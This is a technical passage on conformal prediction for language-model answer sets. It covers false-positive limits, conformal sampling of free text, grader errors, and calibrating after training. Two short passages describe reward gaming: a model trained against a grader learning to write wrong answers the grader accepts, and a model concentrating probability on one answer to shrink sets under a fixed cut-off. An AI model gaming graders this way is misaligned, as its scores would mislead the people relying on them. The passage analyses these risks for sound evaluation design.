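One proposal is to replace each loss with the worst loss at that cut-off or any more lenient one. This restores the guarantee for any loss that meets the target at the most lenient cut-off, but it gives usefully small sets only when the loss is nearly monotone. The replacement does not help with F1 over whole answers. With 100 candidates and three correct answers, the full list has an F1 of 0.06 and so a loss (1 − F1) of 0.94, which means the replacement loss is at least 0.94 at every cut-off.

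One of their experiments does control an "F1 score", but defines it differently, as the highest word-level F1 between any answer in the set and any recorded answer to the question. Adding wrong answers can never lower this score, so it is a softer version of "at least one acceptable answer" and does not limit how many wrong answers the set contains.

Two papers from 2026 relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps, first that a monotone loss makes the procedure stable and then that stability controls the risk. Stability means, roughly, that adding or removing one question barely changes the outcome, and a procedure can be stable without a monotone loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a fixed grid of cut-offs, provided that the calibration set is large relative to the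 grid. In principle, either approach could support a guarantee on F1. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) keeps the monotone setting and describes a way to improve any valid method of choosing the cut-off.

### Limits on wrong answers

A chemist who screens molecules on a computer has to test each candidate in a laboratory, so wrong answers cost money. For this case, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, replace the coverage guarantee with a limit on the number of wrong answers in the set, then recover as many right ones as they can.

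Their method ranks the candidates by probability and considers the top one, the top two, and so on. A small neural network estimates how many wrong answers each of these sets contains. Calibration puts a cut-off on that estimate, and the method returns the largest set below it. To keep the expected number of wrong answers at or below k, the cut-off must satisfy

(B + total wrong answers on the calibration questions) / (n + 1) ≤ k

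where B is now the number of candidates considered per question. With 99 calibration questions, 100 candidates and a limit of five, the calibration sets may contain 400 wrong answers in total, or about four each. With 600 candidates, B alone exceeds the 500 that the limit allows, so every set would be empty.

A second version limits how often a set contains more than k wrong answers. If the limit is 10%, at least 90 of the 99 calibration sets must contain k or fewer wrong answers.

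In the drug-screening test, the new method recovered 36.1% of the right molecules when limited to an average of five wrong ones, compared with 29.8% for a list of fixed length. Sets calibrated to contain every right molecule 90% of the time recovered 97.2%, but included 63.6 wrong molecules on average. With its limit set to 63.6, the new method recovered 97.0%. It therefore offers no improvement at that limit, but it lets the chemist choose the limit in advance.

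Limiting the wrong answers in a set doesn't guarantee that it contains any right ones, since an empty set always satisfies the limit. A single cut-off can't guarantee limits on both wrong answers and missed right answers for every model, because a more lenient cut-off misses fewer right answers but admits more wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues can control several losses at once by using the most lenient of the cut-offs chosen for each loss, but this works only if every loss falls as the sets grow.

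Fisch and colleagues limit the number of wrong answers in the set rather than their share of it. Limiting the share would guarantee a level of precision, but they argue that it leads to many empty sets when few candidates are right.

### Conformal language modelling

These methods assume a list of candidates with scores. For free text, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the sampling procedure itself:

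1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its probability is too low or if it is too similar to a response already in the set.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set.
4. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples. If not, sample again.

This procedure has cut-offs for quality, similarity and stopping. If the samples were independent and each had a 40% chance of being acceptable, five would be enough for 90% coverage, since the chance that all five are unacceptable is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. With a 20% chance, it would take 11, and with a 10% chance 22, which is more than the limit allows. The real chance is unknown and varies by question, so the stopping rule has to estimate when the set is good enough.

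Quach and colleagues test many combinations of the three cut-offs on the calibration questions. For each combination, they count the questions whose set contains no acceptable response, and calculate the probability of seeing so few failures if the true failure rate were above the target. They keep the combinations for which this probability is very low, after correcting for the number of combinations tested, and choose the one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

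The resulting guarantee is stronger than the usual conformal one. With 95% probability over the choice of calibration data, coverage is at least 90%, whereas split conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average over possible calibration sets. But the stronger guarantee allows fewer misses. With 99 calibration questions, split conformal prediction allows nine, while a single combination can have at most four and still pass this test.

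In trials on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, the average failure rate stayed within the target. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets that were less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples, averaged over target failure rates. On the two tasks with longer texts, the two approaches gave sets of comparable size.

The X-ray task is closest to a list-all question. A report is acceptable only if an automatic labeller assigns it the same results on all 14 labels as the radiologist's report. Each sample is therefore a complete answer set, and the method guarantees that one of the reports is entirely right but does not identify which. Quach and colleagues address this with a second calibration, which selects individual sentences and guarantees, at a chosen rate, that all of them are correct.

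If too few of the 20 samples are acceptable, no combination passes and the method returns no answer. Li and colleagues measured the same obstacle for sampled answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates a family of output distributions instead of filtering finished responses. It also cites work from 2025 and 2026 that calibrates when a reasoning model should stop thinking or when to reject an agent's attempt at a task.

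### Incomplete keys and lenient graders

Errors in the calibration data affect each promise differently:

| Promise | Key omits acceptable answers | Grader accepts wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one acceptable answer | Sets too large, promise holds | Promise can fail |
| Every acceptable answer | Sets too small, promise can fail | Promise can fail |
| Limited share missed | Depends on which answers are missing | Promise can fail |
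| Limited number of wrong answers | Sets too small, promise holds | Promise can fail |

Suppose the key for summary 8 omits the code with a probability of 0.55. The highest probability recorded for that summary is then 0.45, so the cut-off for "at least one" falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the new set grows from two codes to three. Quach and colleagues prove that such omissions don't invalidate their method's coverage guarantee. The guarantee holds however many acceptable answers the calibration grader rejects, as long as it never accepts an unacceptable one. Exact string matching therefore makes these sets larger than necessary but not less reliable.

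The guarantee of including every acceptable answer is not protected in this way. If the keys for summaries 6 and 9 omit their least probable codes (0.10 and 0.05), the cut-off rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the new set shrinks from six codes to four. Only six of the nine calibration sets (67%) then contain every code in their full keys, although the target is 80%. Real keys probably cause the same problem, because they tend to omit less familiar answers, which a model is also likely to rate low.

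If the grader accepts some wrong answers, true coverage can fall below the guaranteed level. Suppose a set contains an answer the grader accepts 90% of the time, but in a tenth of those cases the only accepted answer is wrong. The true coverage is then 81%.

Fisch and colleagues sketch a correction in their 2020 paper but do not fully prove it. People check a sample of questions and record how often the best-scored answer that the grader accepts is wrong. If the rate is 5%, the developer needs a nominal coverage of 0.90/0.95, or about 95%, to get a true coverage of 90%. At 10%, the nominal coverage would have to be 100%. The sketch assumes that the grader is at least as reliable on answers the model scores highly as on other answers. A model trained against the same grader may violate this assumption, because training can lead it to write wrong answers that the grader accepts. The calibration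 grader should therefore be stricter than the training grader, or at least different from it.

### Training first and calibrating afterwards

A guarantee needs a fixed model. The e-closure paper states the condition explicitly: the trained model stays fixed, and the calibration questions and the new question must be exchangeable given the data used to train it. This gives a natural order of work:

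1. Train the model with a set-valued reward.
2. Freeze the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the way of scoring answers.
3. Collect questions that played no part in training and check their keys.
4. Choose one of the promises and calculate its cut-off.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after any change to the model, or at least repeat step 4 on questions that are still unused.

The score can be a token probability, the frequency of an answer in repeated samples, or the model's stated confidence in each answer. Calibration provides the coverage whichever score the developer chooses, so training is meant to shrink the sets by raising the scores of acceptable answers above those of wrong ones. Yang and Liu found smaller sets for more accurate models, which is consistent with this, but they compared different models, not one model before and after training.

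Single-answer training can make calibration harder. Among the patients who cough up blood, tuberculosis has a probability of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis have 0.30 each. A model that samples diagnoses in these proportions gives the true disease a frequency of at least 0.30, so a cut-off of 0.30 covers every patient with a set of three diseases. Single-answer training pushes the model towards always saying tuberculosis. If it always does, the true disease has a frequency of 0 for 60% of the patients, and a 90% coverage target forces the cut-off to 0, which admits every disease in the list. On a free-text question, where the set can only contain answers that the model produces, 90% coverage would be impossible.

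A fixed-length list limits coverage in a similar way. The three-answer lists of Puri and colleagues contained the right answer to about 27% of the HotPotQA questions, so no cut-off could raise their coverage above that. Rewards that keep several plausible answers in the model's output therefore prepare the model for calibration better than exact match on one answer does, even if the top answer is slightly less accurate.

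Calibrating before training fails because the cut-off is chosen from the model's old scores. Suppose the right answer has a probability of at least 0.15 for 90% of the calibration questions. If reinforcement learning then makes the model overconfident, the right answer might reach 0.15 for only 70% of new questions, and the old cut-off would give 70% coverage. If training instead raised the probabilities of right and wrong answers alike, coverage would hold but the sets would be too long. Calibrating on the training questions also makes coverage too low, because the model has learned their answers and scores them higher than the answers to new questions.

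Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to correct for a change in the mix of questions when the model stays the same. They weight each calibration question by its type's share of questions in the new setting divided by its share in the calibration set. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 50 routine and 50 complicated patients, then moves the system to a clinic where 90% of patients are complicated. A complicated patient's weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a routine one's is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A 10% target allows nine misses of either type without weights, but with weights the cut-off for a new complicated patient can miss at most four of the 50 complicated ones. The correction works only if the right answers depend on the patient's details in the same way in both places, and weights alone can't fix a cut-off from an older version of the model.

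A developer could also build calibration into the reward, for example by favoring small conformal sets. Vishwakarma and colleagues did something similar when they trained a small scoring network to shrink the sets without changing the language model. If reinforcement learning changed the language model itself, the program would have to recalculate the cut-off as the model changed. With a fixed cut-off, the model could increase its reward by giving one answer nearly all the probability, which shrinks every set whether or not that answer is right. If the program recalculated the cut-off on a separate batch at each step, this overconfidence would push right answers below the old cut-off, so the new cut-off would be lower and the sets would grow again. The final model would still need fresh calibration questions, because the reward would have shaped its scores on all the earlier ones.
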